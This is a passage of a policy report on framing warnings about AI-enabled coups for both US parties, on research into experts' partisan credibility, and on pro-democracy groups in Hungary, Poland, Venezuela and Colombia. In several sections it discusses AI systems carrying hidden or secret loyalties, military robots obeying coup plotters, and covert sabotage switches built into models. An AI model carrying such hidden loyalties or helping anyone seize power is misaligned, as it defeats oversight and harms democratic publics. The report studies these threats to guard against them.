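Most adults in the CBS poll suspected AI companies of using the technology to gain power, so people in both parties should be willing to listen to a warning about chief executives in general. Naming one makes the warning more partisan. Davidson, for example, told AXRP that Elon Musk was changing the instructions given to his chatbot, Grok, to promote views he liked, "in a totally shameless way". Many Republicans would hear that as an attack on their side, while many Democrats would hear a similar complaint about the head of Anthropic as repeating the Trump administration's line. Even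 a warning that names no one may sound more Democratic than it used to, because Democrats spent the 2026 campaign attacking technology billionaires.

### Presidents

A president could carry out much of a power grab openly. In what Davidson calls an executive coup, an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves powers into his own office until no real check is left. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He told AXRP that a president with AI could argue that military robots should simply obey the commander-in-chief, since nobody has required drones to check whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks that would defeat the Constitution's purpose of limiting the president's control of the army. But the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he isn't confident that the text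 rules them out.

The safeguards here restrict the government. They include Forethought's limits on who may supply and command military AI, as well as training government AI to follow the law.

People in the president's party are likely to hear this warning as an accusation, whatever its author meant. Davidson spoke mostly of "the head of state", but to hear it that way a hostile listener would need only his remarks that Trump had clashed with the military over using it against protests and that many commentators think democratic backsliding is under way in the United States.

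Davidson does not claim to know whether a president or a company is the greater danger. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a coup needs two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which multiply to 16 per cent. He then said the figure should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a president. The estimate therefore doesn't help an author decide which to name.

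### Military officers

A military coup succeeds when soldiers believe that it already has, Davidson told AXRP, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Nobody wants to fight on the losing side, so each soldier tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters therefore seize the radio stations and announce that they have won. They may also gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can take power this way even if most of the rest would prefer the old government. Davidson thinks robots could make this easier, because it would be enough for 10 per cent of them to obey the plotters if the others were programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

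Neither party is likely to feel targeted by a warning about plotting generals. But the warning is less urgent in the United States, because military coups are very rare in established democracies and Davidson thinks American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution.

Forethought suggests two ways to divide control of armed robots. One is to have junior officers each command a small group, so that a general would have to act through human subordinates. The other is to require several people to approve any order to a large group, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Both would also limit the president, who commands the generals. An author could therefore argue for limiting presidents while mentioning only the army, but the president's supporters would probably notice and call the proposal interference with civilian control.

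### China

A warning about China offends neither party, and Republicans are especially receptive to it because they care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI.

China could threaten other countries through espionage, and its rulers could use AI against their own people. Forethought expects major rivals to have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and thinks a few insiders could achieve a lot with a government's hackers and researchers behind them. It still considers the projects' own leaders the greatest source of secret loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia were at very large risk of an executive coup, or of rulers using AI to make their power permanent, because those rulers start from such a strong position. He finds it "a bit hopeless" to think about how to prevent this. Refusing to sell these countries AI would probably only delay it, since China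 will develop its own and could sell it to other autocracies.

Fear of China can also make a coup at home easier. In Davidson's example, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its military, and a president with a record of punishing opponents overrules critics who say that robots obeying him would let him stage a coup.

The same fear supports calls for a single national AI project like the Manhattan Project. Forethought thinks such a project would make coups more likely for several reasons. Outside auditors would know far less than the project about how to hide and detect loyalties, and no rival system of similar ability could monitor its AI. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty could affect all the AI they used.

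A single project also has advantages. It could reduce the pressure to race, leave more money for safety and make models harder for foreign spies to steal. Davidson told AXRP that a very well-designed one might even lower the risk of a coup, because companies and presidents currently face so few restraints, though he would prefer several regulated projects.

Anyone who names China should therefore be specific about the remedy. Stricter control over who can change a model would protect it from foreign spies and, if the rules applied to senior staff, from the company's own chief executive. An author who recommends such controls can appeal to Republican concern about China without arguing for centralisation.

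### An office with no name attached

Rose Hadshar first wrote her 80,000 Hours guide about AI-enabled coups. She told 80,000 Hours that she changed the subject to extreme power concentration partly because she had come to care more about other ways power could become concentrated. She also thought coups were a "spicy" subject that people would fight over, and she advises other researchers that "boring is good".

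In one of her scenarios, a few oligarchs come to decide foreign policy and investment without a coup. Americans still vote, but the parties use AI systems run by large technology companies to choose their candidates, who all approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over the size of state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A warning limited to presidents or generals would not cover this scenario.

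Leaving out the name has drawbacks, though. Listeners may supply one themselves, as a reader in April 2025 could easily have done with Forethought's "popular president". A general warning about "concentrated power" also doesn't specify what a legislator should prohibit. Naming the office and the specific power solves the second problem but only part of the first, because everyone knows who the president is.

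### What each party fears

People on the right who talk about AI and tyranny mostly mean censorship by officials and technology companies. Andreessen, Trump and Vance have all warned of it, and Vance called it "authoritarian censorship".

People on the left fear a power grab by the Trump administration together with the company owners who benefit from its policies. Senator Murphy thinks the industry controls the White House. Chen (2026) puts more emphasis on the government in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society. He argues that Trump is not really deregulating AI, and that the government is "using extraordinary power to pursue political goals" that will probably be disastrous for workers, communities and the environment. He says it is reducing the financial risk of building data centres, opening markets for AI infrastructure aligned with the United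 States, and buying shares in important companies.

None of these people was talking about a coup. Vance was mainly arguing against regulation, and Chen's subject is industrial policy. But both sides fear officials and companies working together, and one law could address both fears by requiring officials to publish what they ask AI companies to do and what the companies get in return. That would expose both requests to suppress opinions and deals over shares. An author who wants support for such a law should probably avoid both "censorship" and "oligarchs", because each is an elite cue from which half the audience will infer which side is behind the law.

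### Safeguards that strengthen someone else

Government control over AI companies guards against their executives but gives officials more power, as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would. Companies left alone can still refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, but nobody checks what their executives build.

Even audits involve this trade-off. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to switch off its systems if a government tries to use them to seize power. An audit that finds every hidden loyalty would remove this protection too. Davidson opposes such measures. When AXRP asked him about employees secretly sabotaging a model to prevent coups, he said this was too similar to inserting a secret loyalty and should be taboo. He seems right, since outsiders couldn't tell a company's good secrets from its bad ones.

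Hadshar says people disagree about whether they would rather have the United States government or Google as dictator of the world. Those who choose Google expect it to be more competent, and those who choose the government think it represents people better and faces stronger checks. She doesn't think there is a reliable answer. Many voters' answers probably depend on who is president, as their trust in federal regulation of AI already does.

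A partial solution is to give power to people outside both groups. Forethought recommends sharing information about AI systems with independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties, and writing contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses. Davidson suggests that one company's system could control a military robot while a rival's could shut it down. Hadshar wants Congress, the courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI, so that it isn't limited to the executive branch. These measures would take time and money, and more people would learn sensitive information. But they don't require anyone to decide whether presidents or chief executives are worse, which makes them easier to defend to both parties.

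### The reversal test

Authors can check a proposal for hidden partisanship with the reversal test, which means asking whether they would support the same safeguard if the other party held office. Forethought's rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests is a good test case because hardly anyone would object to it as a slogan. The rule limits government AI to legitimate state functions, requires oversight by several groups, and forbids using it to consolidate the power of those in office.

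Suppose a Democrat drafts a law based on this rule with Trump in mind. She wants to stop an agency from using AI before an election to send millions of personal messages crediting the president with a tax cut. She then imagines a Democratic president whose health department uses AI to find uninsured people and urge them to join a programme the party campaigned on. If she would allow that, she can't simply forbid messages that help the president's party. She could instead let agencies use AI to tell people about services they qualify for, but not to choose recipients by their likely vote or to mention any politician.

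She also has to decide who will judge what counts as partisan. If the president can appoint and dismiss the judge, the law will do little under either party, as she would quickly see by imagining a Republican president. A judge who serves a fixed term and needs votes from both parties to be confirmed would pass that test more easily, though the parties might not agree on anyone.

Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" shows how one part of a rule can pass the test while another fails. People in either party could accept its demand that models be truthful and neutral. But the order also singled out diversity, equity and inclusion. A Republican applying the test would have to imagine a Democratic president with the same power to name ideologies, who might list opposition to abortion or doubts about climate change. That Republican might still accept the neutrality requirement, but probably not the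 power to name particular ideologies.

Leaders could accept a rule that binds them if they think about their successors. Forethought notes that a leader who deploys loyal AI sets a precedent for the next one. It also notes that George Washington and most later presidents chose not to seek a third term, and that the Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block bills, even though a simple majority could abolish it. These precedents are encouraging but not very strong, since Franklin Roosevelt sought a third term and senators have already abolished the filibuster for appointments.

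The test can fail if both parties support a bad rule because each hopes to use it, which could easily happen with surveillance. Authors may also think themselves fairer than they are when they imagine what they would accept, so asking someone from the other party is more reliable.

Symmetrical wording can also misstate an unequal risk. Only one party holds the presidency at a time, and one leader may be ignoring courts or replacing independent officials while the other party's leaders have done nothing similar. Writing that "either party could abuse AI" would then be true but misleading, since readers might conclude that both parties posed an equally distant danger. Likewise, a report that gave equal space to the risk of executive coups in China and in the United States would contradict Davidson's estimates.

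Authors can apply a test of even-handedness to the rules they propose and not to the evidence they report. A law on government AI should bind every president equally, but a report on how presidents have used AI should say what each one did, even if the list is much longer for one of them. Whether to also call a sitting leader the main danger is a separate decision with its own drawbacks.

### When each side wants its own guardians

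People who believe these warnings may respond by trying to put their own allies in charge. A Republican who thinks the left runs AI companies could demand overseers loyal to Trump, and a Democrat who fears Trump could want friendly executives to run the companies. Each would call this a safeguard. A president who feared that China or a company would seize power first might also speed up his own AI programme. Forethought's list of motives for a power grab includes the belief that not seizing power would lead to something unacceptable, such as a catastrophe or extreme misuse of AI, and a warning about other people's power grabs could encourage that belief.

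The objection is serious because political parties normally solve problems by appointing their own people. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Davidson that the way to prevent executive coups was presumably to elect people who wouldn't stage them. Davidson answered with rules that would apply to anyone, such as having military systems report to many different people. His answer better suits a country where the parties alternate in power, because the other party may win the next election.

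The best reply to people who want their own side to win the race is that only one person or a small group can end up in control, so very few of them would share the power. Forethought argues that even a coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace all of them, including the closest allies, with loyal AI. A senator who helps a president of his own party gain this kind of control would depend entirely on the president's goodwill. He can accept this argument without trusting the other party or thinking badly of the president, so it may persuade committed partisans better than an appeal to democracy would.

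A warning about AI power grabs will not persuade the leader who expects to be in control, or people convinced that their opponents are about to strike. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported dictators of doubtful loyalty because each feared that the other would gain the country instead. How the warning describes the danger probably makes some difference here. Presenting one person as the whole problem makes replacing that person look like the whole solution. If the warning instead describes a position from which anyone could take over, supporters of a friendly candidate have to explain why his successor should have the same power.

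## Do experts lose trust when they take a political side?

Experts who endorse a candidate lose a lot of trust among the other candidate's supporters and gain very little from their own side. They usually lose much less when they recommend a policy. Researchers have barely tested how trust changes when an expert criticises something an official has done, although people who warn about AI-enabled authoritarianism will often want to do that.

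The table separates four things an expert might do, with invented examples.

| Act | Example | Effect on trust in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a finding | "In our tests, this model obeyed illegal orders from a head of state." | Usually none, though some people trust a finding less if it suits the other party |
| Recommending a policy | "Two people should have to approve any order to armed robots." | Small on average, but it depends on the policy |
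| Criticising an official's action | "The president was wrong to cancel that rule." | Almost untested on its own |
| Endorsing a candidate | "Vote for the challenger." | Large loss among the other candidate's supporters |

### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Trump's handling of COVID-19. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning about the endorsement affects people's trust in the journal. He recruited 4,260 Americans online in the summer of 2021 and randomly assigned half to read about the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

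Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 standard deviations lower on whether its advice was well informed, and 0.63 lower on whether it was unbiased. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call a change of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Biden supporters rated the journal 0.11 higher on being informed, but their view of its impartiality did not reliably change. In a population split equally between the two groups, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

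The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the new design asked for Nature's articles, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, although those scientists had not endorsed anyone.

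Zhang asked which candidate would handle the pandemic better and which made better use of scientific knowledge. In this experiment, the endorsement changed the answers little, if at all, but it reduced trust in the journal. Zhang did not measure votes.

Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, found similar effects for other journals and for the 2024 election. In three experiments with 6,281 people in total, some participants read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same description with extracts from its election editorial. They report that trust in science fell mainly among moderates and conservatives. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, adds that liberals' responses were small and not statistically significant. Pielke has long argued against partisan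 advocacy by scientific institutions, but his account matches the study's own summary. The loss among moderates matters because they are often the voters and legislators a bipartisan cause needs most.

Biden supporters may not have gained trust in Nature partly because they already trusted it more than Trump supporters did, which left less room for improvement on a five-point scale. Taking a side can raise trust among sympathisers. Pielke cites a study of the March for Science, a set of rallies in 2017 that many people saw as a protest against Trump. Liberals became more positive about scientists afterwards and conservatives became more negative. The study compared opinions before and after the rallies and was not an experiment. Even if the rallies caused both changes, a cause that needs support from both parties would benefit little from gaining trust in one and losing it in the other.

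### Political posts by scientists

Most researchers never endorse a candidate, but many comment on politics online. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg examined the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 per cent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of other American users.

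They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented scientists, whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. The percentages below compare each kind of scientist with a politically neutral one.

| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
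| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

A separate sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. The averages hide differences between the parties. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally and trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred scientists who leaned moderately Republican, but had less confidence in the most conservative ones. A scientist on the right may therefore gain some trust among Republicans but lose a lot among Democrats. Scientists on the left seem to gain almost no trust among Democrats.

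This gives some support to Leicht's warning that AI policy groups could lose Democrats by talking about American supremacy. However, the fictional scientists posted about subjects such as abortion, which divide the parties far more than AI does.

Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment found. The scientists thought that giving opinions within their own expertise was more acceptable than commenting on other subjects. If researchers on AI and political power also overestimate the penalty, some of them are probably censoring themselves more than they need to.

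### Recommending a policy

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether climate scientists can recommend policies without losing credibility, and they published the results in 2017. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* gives the sample as 1,235 Americans. Participants read about a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and saw one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from recent evidence on climate change to a call for a specific policy.

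Wilson's credibility did not fall when he urged action in general or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, in Eos, describes that fall as slight and says the researchers thought what a scientist recommended mattered more than the act of recommending something.

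Beall, Myers and colleagues tested this explanation with 2,453 Americans in *Controversy matters* (2017). In the study, a scientist either gave information or recommended a solution on one of four subjects. The figures, as corrected in 2019, show that recommending a controversial solution reduced the scientist's credibility on flu, increased it on severe weather and made almost no difference on climate change. The effect of recommending a policy therefore varied by subject, so people working on AI can't assume that the climate results will apply to them.

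A rule requiring two people to approve orders to armed robots might do well in such a test, because neither party has yet taken a position on it. A ban on data centres might do worse after the 2026 campaign. These are guesses, but a group could check them with a cheap survey before choosing which safeguard to promote.

### Joining a protest

Protesters can perform any of the four acts, including stating a finding, recommending a policy and attacking a politician. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed 491 Americans two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who shared findings with the media and in public lectures. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, but agreed with both scientists about equally.

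In a second study, with 636 people, the activist was a scientist who had been arrested while blocking a railway. Participants rated the activist's findings 6.7 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 8.2 for those of a scientist who only taught and did research. They also trusted the activist's field somewhat less.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) seem to disagree in *Out of the labs and into the streets*. They gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against oil and gas drilling, in which a scientist joined the protest, only endorsed it, or did not appear. Trust in environmental scientists was about the same in all three versions, among both Republicans and Democrats. But Thürmer and colleagues point out that the study never compared the protesting scientist with one who stayed out of the dispute. In their own study, Thürmer and colleagues showed each participant both kinds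 of scientist, which probably made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in real life.

Dablander and colleagues also found that the scientist's involvement did not increase support for the protesters' policy. Like Zhang's result on the candidates, this suggests that experts may overestimate how much their public backing persuades people. Neither study measured other benefits an expert might want, such as encouraging people who already agree.

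### Why the acts differ

Most of the experimental results are consistent with each other if people trust an expert less when they conclude that the expert belongs to the other party. An endorsement makes the expert's party obvious. Strong political posts make it fairly clear, but Wilson's posts apparently did not, since participants rated all of them as more scientific than political. Zhang similarly suggests that his result differs from Kotcher's because recommending a policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. The nuclear power result fits less well, because a climate scientist who wants more nuclear plants isn't taking an obviously Democratic position. Some people may just have disliked the policy.

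Even sharing a finding can make a researcher seem partisan. In another experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, Democrats trusted economists more if they shared research that suited Democratic views, while Republicans trusted them less. Evidence that AI could help a president escape the courts would suit Democrats while Trump is president, so some Republicans may distrust a researcher just for publishing it. Withholding the finding would avoid that loss of trust but deprive everyone of the information.

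Criticising an official probably falls between recommending a policy and endorsing a candidate. Zhang's participants read criticism of Trump together with an endorsement of Biden, so he could not separate their effects and left that question to future research. The experiments by Syropoulos and colleagues may include relevant evidence, because Pielke says they used all five journals that had attacked Trump in 2020, and Zhang says only three of those explicitly endorsed Biden. But Pielke does not give separate results for each journal.

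A better test would show people the same account of how a president had used AI, in one of three versions. The first would give only the facts, the second would add that the president was wrong, and the third would urge people to vote for his opponent. The test would also vary the president's party. If the second version did little damage to trust, researchers could criticise a president's conduct more freely than many now think. Experts might also lose less trust if they criticised officials of both parties when both deserve it, since that makes their own party harder to guess, but none of these experiments tested that idea.

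### Time, officials and other kinds of expert

Like the experiments on party cues, these studies measured opinions soon after people read a short text, and Zhang says he doesn't know how long the effects last. He also says he showed that an endorsement can do this damage, not that Nature's did in 2020. Most people never hear what a journal or an AI researcher thinks of a candidate. But conservative media reported the journals' endorsements widely, and an opponent can find an old post and publicise it years later.

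Rebuilding trust may be difficult. CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests* describes a University of Amsterdam study that surveyed 7,800 Americans and tested five ways to raise conservatives' trust in scientists. The distrust it calls "unbudging" built up over many years, so that description may not apply to trust lost over one endorsement. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large experiment on 20 ways to strengthen trust in climate scientists, says there is little evidence so far on what works.

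Officials may react differently from the public. They can ask for an expert's record, and they may need the expert's help whatever they think of that record, as some of Trump's officials needed Anthropic's help. A researcher who writes about coups has much less to offer a White House.

The clearest example involving officials comes from Frank Press, who led the National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s. Pielke asked him in 2006 why the Academy had never studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Press said that about 60 per cent of its members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed even a balanced report. This is one man's recollection two decades later, and Reagan's officials might have ignored an unfavourable report anyway. But the members had signed as individuals, so the case is still a warning to research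 groups that rely on disclaimers saying their staff speak only for themselves.

Experts also reach the public through journalists. Alabrese and colleagues had 135 journalists from several countries, many of them liberal, rate the invented scientists. The journalists found Republican scientists 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones, and Democratic scientists only 5 per cent less, a difference that could be due to chance. An expert who sounds Democratic may therefore get friendly coverage and not notice how much it reduces Republicans' trust.

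None of these experiments tested a university, a think tank or an AI researcher. The closest evidence on AI researchers comes from surveys of American adults from 2023 to 2025, reported in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*. People viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. But views of AI scientists were less politicised than views of the other two groups, so AI researchers may still have some trust among Republicans to lose. The surveys ended before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 campaign, either of which could have changed this.

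### Groups that people already see as partisan

Some groups may reasonably doubt that they would gain anything by keeping quiet about politics. Officials have already called AI safety left-wing, and a group funded by a Democratic donor could keep quiet and still face the same accusation.

Zhang's results partly support this objection. Before showing people anything, he asked how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure of it. Kotcher's experiment also supports the objection. Conservatives rated Wilson as less credible whether or not he recommended a policy, so staying silent about policy would not have won them over.

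But the Trump supporters who expected an endorsement still lost between a third and a half as much trust as those who didn't, so confirming a suspicion does some damage. People who suspect a group of partisanship also differ in how sure they are. A Republican legislator's aide who has only heard that AI safety groups are left-wing could still change her mind, but an official who has spent a year attacking them probably won't. A group that decides it has no trust left to lose is probably thinking mainly of its loudest critics.

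An expert whom both parties will listen to can also be very useful. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment on how endorsements affected people's willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. An endorsement by Trump reduced willingness by 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, raised it by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the negative effect of Trump's. A group with a partisan reputation may not be able to play this role, but it could avoid making it harder for others to do so.

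An endorsement can reduce trust in people who had no part in it, which is a reason for restraint even if the group has no reputation left to protect. Trump supporters in Zhang's study lost some trust in all American scientists because of one journal's endorsement, and the protester's arrest reduced trust in a whole field. AI safety is small and has a few large donors, so outsiders could easily treat one organisation's endorsement as the view of everyone in the field. The organisation would get any benefit from the endorsement, but researchers who had stayed out of the election would share the loss of trust.

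## How have pro-democracy groups kept or lost credibility as democracy eroded?

Groups that defend courts, elections and the press have almost always been called partisan once a government began to weaken those checks. The ones that kept the most credibility generally fought particular measures through courts and legislatures, and accepted that the elected government could finish its term. This pattern comes from a handful of countries, though, and the groups' tactics may not be the reason they kept their credibility.

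A group can look partisan even if it never changes its standards. In an invented example, a legal charity sues whenever a government ignores a court order. Over twenty ordinary years, it files about ten cases against each party. Then a new government starts ignoring court orders routinely, and the charity files thirty cases in two years, all against the same party. A minister can point to those cases and accuse the charity of bias. If the charity sued less often to look balanced, it would be treating this government more leniently than earlier ones. A group that warns about AI-enabled authoritarianism has the same problem if one president is doing most of the things it warns about.

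### Hungary

In 2017, during the 16 years that Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, governed Hungary, the country passed a law on foreign funding. It required groups that received more than about €23,000 from abroad to list their donors and label themselves "foreign-funded", according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Peter Magyar a desființat Oficiul pentru Apărarea Suveranităţii, organizație creată de Orban*. Because the label depended on a group's money, careful wording could not avoid it. Hungary repealed the law in 2021, after the European Union's highest court ruled against it.

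A law passed in late 2023 went further by creating the Sovereignty Protection Office. The office could not impose penalties, but it could investigate any organisation, including news media, that officials suspected of harming public opinion on subjects as broad as the family or Christian culture. It targeted the anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary and the investigative news site Átlátszó, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). *Zlikwidowali urząd stworzony przez Orbana. Jest decyzja parlamentu*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports that the office regularly accused activists and journalists of serving foreign interests, and that media close to Orbán then spread the accusations. This could shift attention from the corruption a group had reported to the source of its funding.

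In May 2025 a Fidesz legislator proposed giving Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office more power, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Hungary* (2026). The plans included fines of 25 times the money a group had received, according to *Koniec „putinizacji” Węgier?* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. In February 2026 an adviser to the European Union's court concluded that the office's existing mandate violated fundamental rights and could lead journalists to censor themselves.

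Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar. On 30 June parliament abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office by 135 votes to 44, with six abstentions, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). Fidesz voted against. The Ministry of Justice took over the office's assets but none of its functions, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). Parliament also put public media under a board whose members come from the government, the opposition and the media professions, so Fidesz has some protection now that it is out of power.

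Magyar told parliament that the office had served Russia's interests, not Hungary's, an accusation much like those the office used to make against its targets. He may be right, but civic groups that object to the accusation only when Fidesz makes it would confirm what Fidesz says about them.

The election doesn't show that voters trusted these groups, because Magyar had been a Fidesz insider until 2024 and campaigned largely on corruption and the economy. A party removed the office, and the groups contributed mainly by surviving, continuing to publish and taking their complaints to European institutions.

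### Poland

Law and Justice, a nationalist conservative party, governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. It put its own choices on the Constitutional Tribunal and gave parliament control over the council that nominates judges. Party politicians called the judges who objected a self-serving "caste", a word that a judge had used about her own profession in 2016.

Poland's Committee for the Defence of Democracy began in late 2015 and soon drew large crowds, with opposition party leaders marching alongside it. In January 2017 journalists revealed that it had paid about 90,000 zloty to a company owned by its leader, Mateusz Kijowski. He lost his position within months, and the movement shrank. The payments had nothing to do with party loyalty, but even an ordinary scandal can seriously damage a group that a government is trying to discredit.

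Four lawyers started Free Courts in Poland in 2017. They made short videos explaining what the changes to the courts meant and represented judges before European courts, which ruled against the government several times. The government could not easily call those courts part of the opposition, so it accused the European Union of interfering. Street protests also had some effect when they had a limited aim. In July 2017 crowds demanded that President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the governing Law and Justice party, veto three bills on the courts. He vetoed two but signed revised versions that December.

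After a coalition of opposition parties took office in Poland in December 2023, some of the courts' defenders joined it. Adam Bodnar, a former human rights ombudsman, became justice minister. One founder of Free Courts became his deputy, and another won a seat in the European Parliament for the main governing party. They were well qualified to repair the courts, but Law and Justice could now say that they had always been politicians.

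The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Warsaw group that had criticised Law and Justice for years, kept more distance. When the new government replaced the managers of public television and radio within days of taking office, the foundation questioned whether the government had a legal basis for doing so. Party loyalty does not explain that criticism. It is unknown whether the criticism raised the foundation's standing among Law and Justice voters.

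The groups are still working amid an unresolved dispute. Hungary's new government had the votes to amend the constitution, but Poland's could not override a presidential veto, and Karol Nawrocki, the candidate backed by Law and Justice, won the presidency in June 2025. Each side still says the other broke the law on judges.

### Venezuela and Colombia

In *Resisting Backsliding* (2022), the political scientist Laura Gamboa compares two presidents who tried to remove the limits on their power. Hugo Chávez, who took office in Venezuela in 1999, succeeded, and Álvaro Uribe, president of Colombia from 2002 to 2010, failed. Gamboa argues that their opponents' choices account for much of the difference. A government that erodes democracy gradually still wants to look democratic, so it has to justify any crackdown to people at home and abroad, and its opponents can make that easy or hard.

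| Opponents' methods | Aim: block or change a measure | Aim: remove the leader before the term ends |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, legislature, elections | Lawsuits, amendments, campaigning. Repression has little appeal and a high cost | Impeachment, recall vote. Repression has more appeal but still a high cost |
| Action outside institutions | Protests or boycotts over a measure. Repression has little appeal but a lower cost | Coups, or strikes meant to force a resignation. Repression has great appeal and a low cost |

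Venezuela's opposition was strong at first. Gamboa (2017), in *Opposition at the Margins*, notes that it won a third of the seats in congress in 2000 and had influence over the state oil company, support in the army and control of much of the media. In April 2002 its leaders turned a mass protest into a coup against President Hugo Chávez, closed congress and annulled the constitution. Chávez was back in power two days later, and his approval rose from 35 per cent in February to 45 per cent in June. He used what he had learned during the coup to force out about 200 military officers.

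In December 2002 Venezuela's opposition called a strike, then made it indefinite in the hope that Chávez would resign. He stayed, and replaced about 18,000 employees of the state oil company with loyalists. In 2005 the opposition boycotted the legislative elections to make him look illegitimate, and his side took every seat. Polls suggested that the opposition could have won about 30 per cent of the seats. After the boycott, the average time to pass a government bill fell from 217 days to 37. A 2009 referendum let Chávez run for re-election indefinitely.

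Uribe's opponents were weaker, with only about a quarter of the seats in congress, and he was very popular. They used procedural rules to slow him down. When he proposed a referendum that would have shrunk congress and brought its elections forward, they insisted on a separate roll-call vote on every question, so each debate took about seven sessions instead of the usual one to four. Meanwhile, congress and the Constitutional Court softened the proposal. The opposition then urged people to stay home, and most of the questions failed because too few people voted.

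Uribe's bill to allow himself a third term was in congress from August 2008 to September 2009. His opponents used delaying tactics such as asking for a minute's silence for a dead colleague and holding a vote on the request. More usefully, they gathered evidence that the campaign for the bill had broken funding limits. Advocacy groups lacked the resources to attend every debate, so they relied on these legislators to put irregularities on the record for use in court. The Constitutional Court struck down the bill three months before the 2010 election, too late for Uribe to try again.

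The left-wing alliance that led the opposition also distanced itself from Colombia's guerrillas, which made it harder for Uribe to present his critics as allies of terrorists. But Gamboa reports that opposition legislators sometimes manufactured the procedural faults they complained about and leaked weak evidence to gain time. A legislator can get away with this, but a research group that did the same would probably lose the reputation that makes its evidence useful.

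### Did the tactics make the difference?

Comparing Chávez's Venezuela with Uribe's Colombia is useful, but other differences between the two countries could also help explain their outcomes. Chávez benefited from rising oil prices after 2003 and spent the money on social programmes, while Uribe faced an unusually respected court. Gamboa shows that Venezuela's opposition started out stronger than Colombia's, which makes it harder to argue that it lost because it was weak.

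Riedl (2025), responding to Gamboa in *Book Symposium*, doubts that moderation always limits repression, since rulers can use the law to punish moderate opponents too. She thinks tactics may affect how legitimate a crackdown looks more than how likely it is. Raúl Madrid, in the same symposium, suggests that opponents may choose moderate methods where the courts and civil society are already strong enough for those methods to work. If so, those conditions would produce both the moderation and the survival of democracy. Gamboa replies that circumstances influence the choice of tactics without determining it, and that the link between moderation and limited repression is weaker once a country has become authoritarian.

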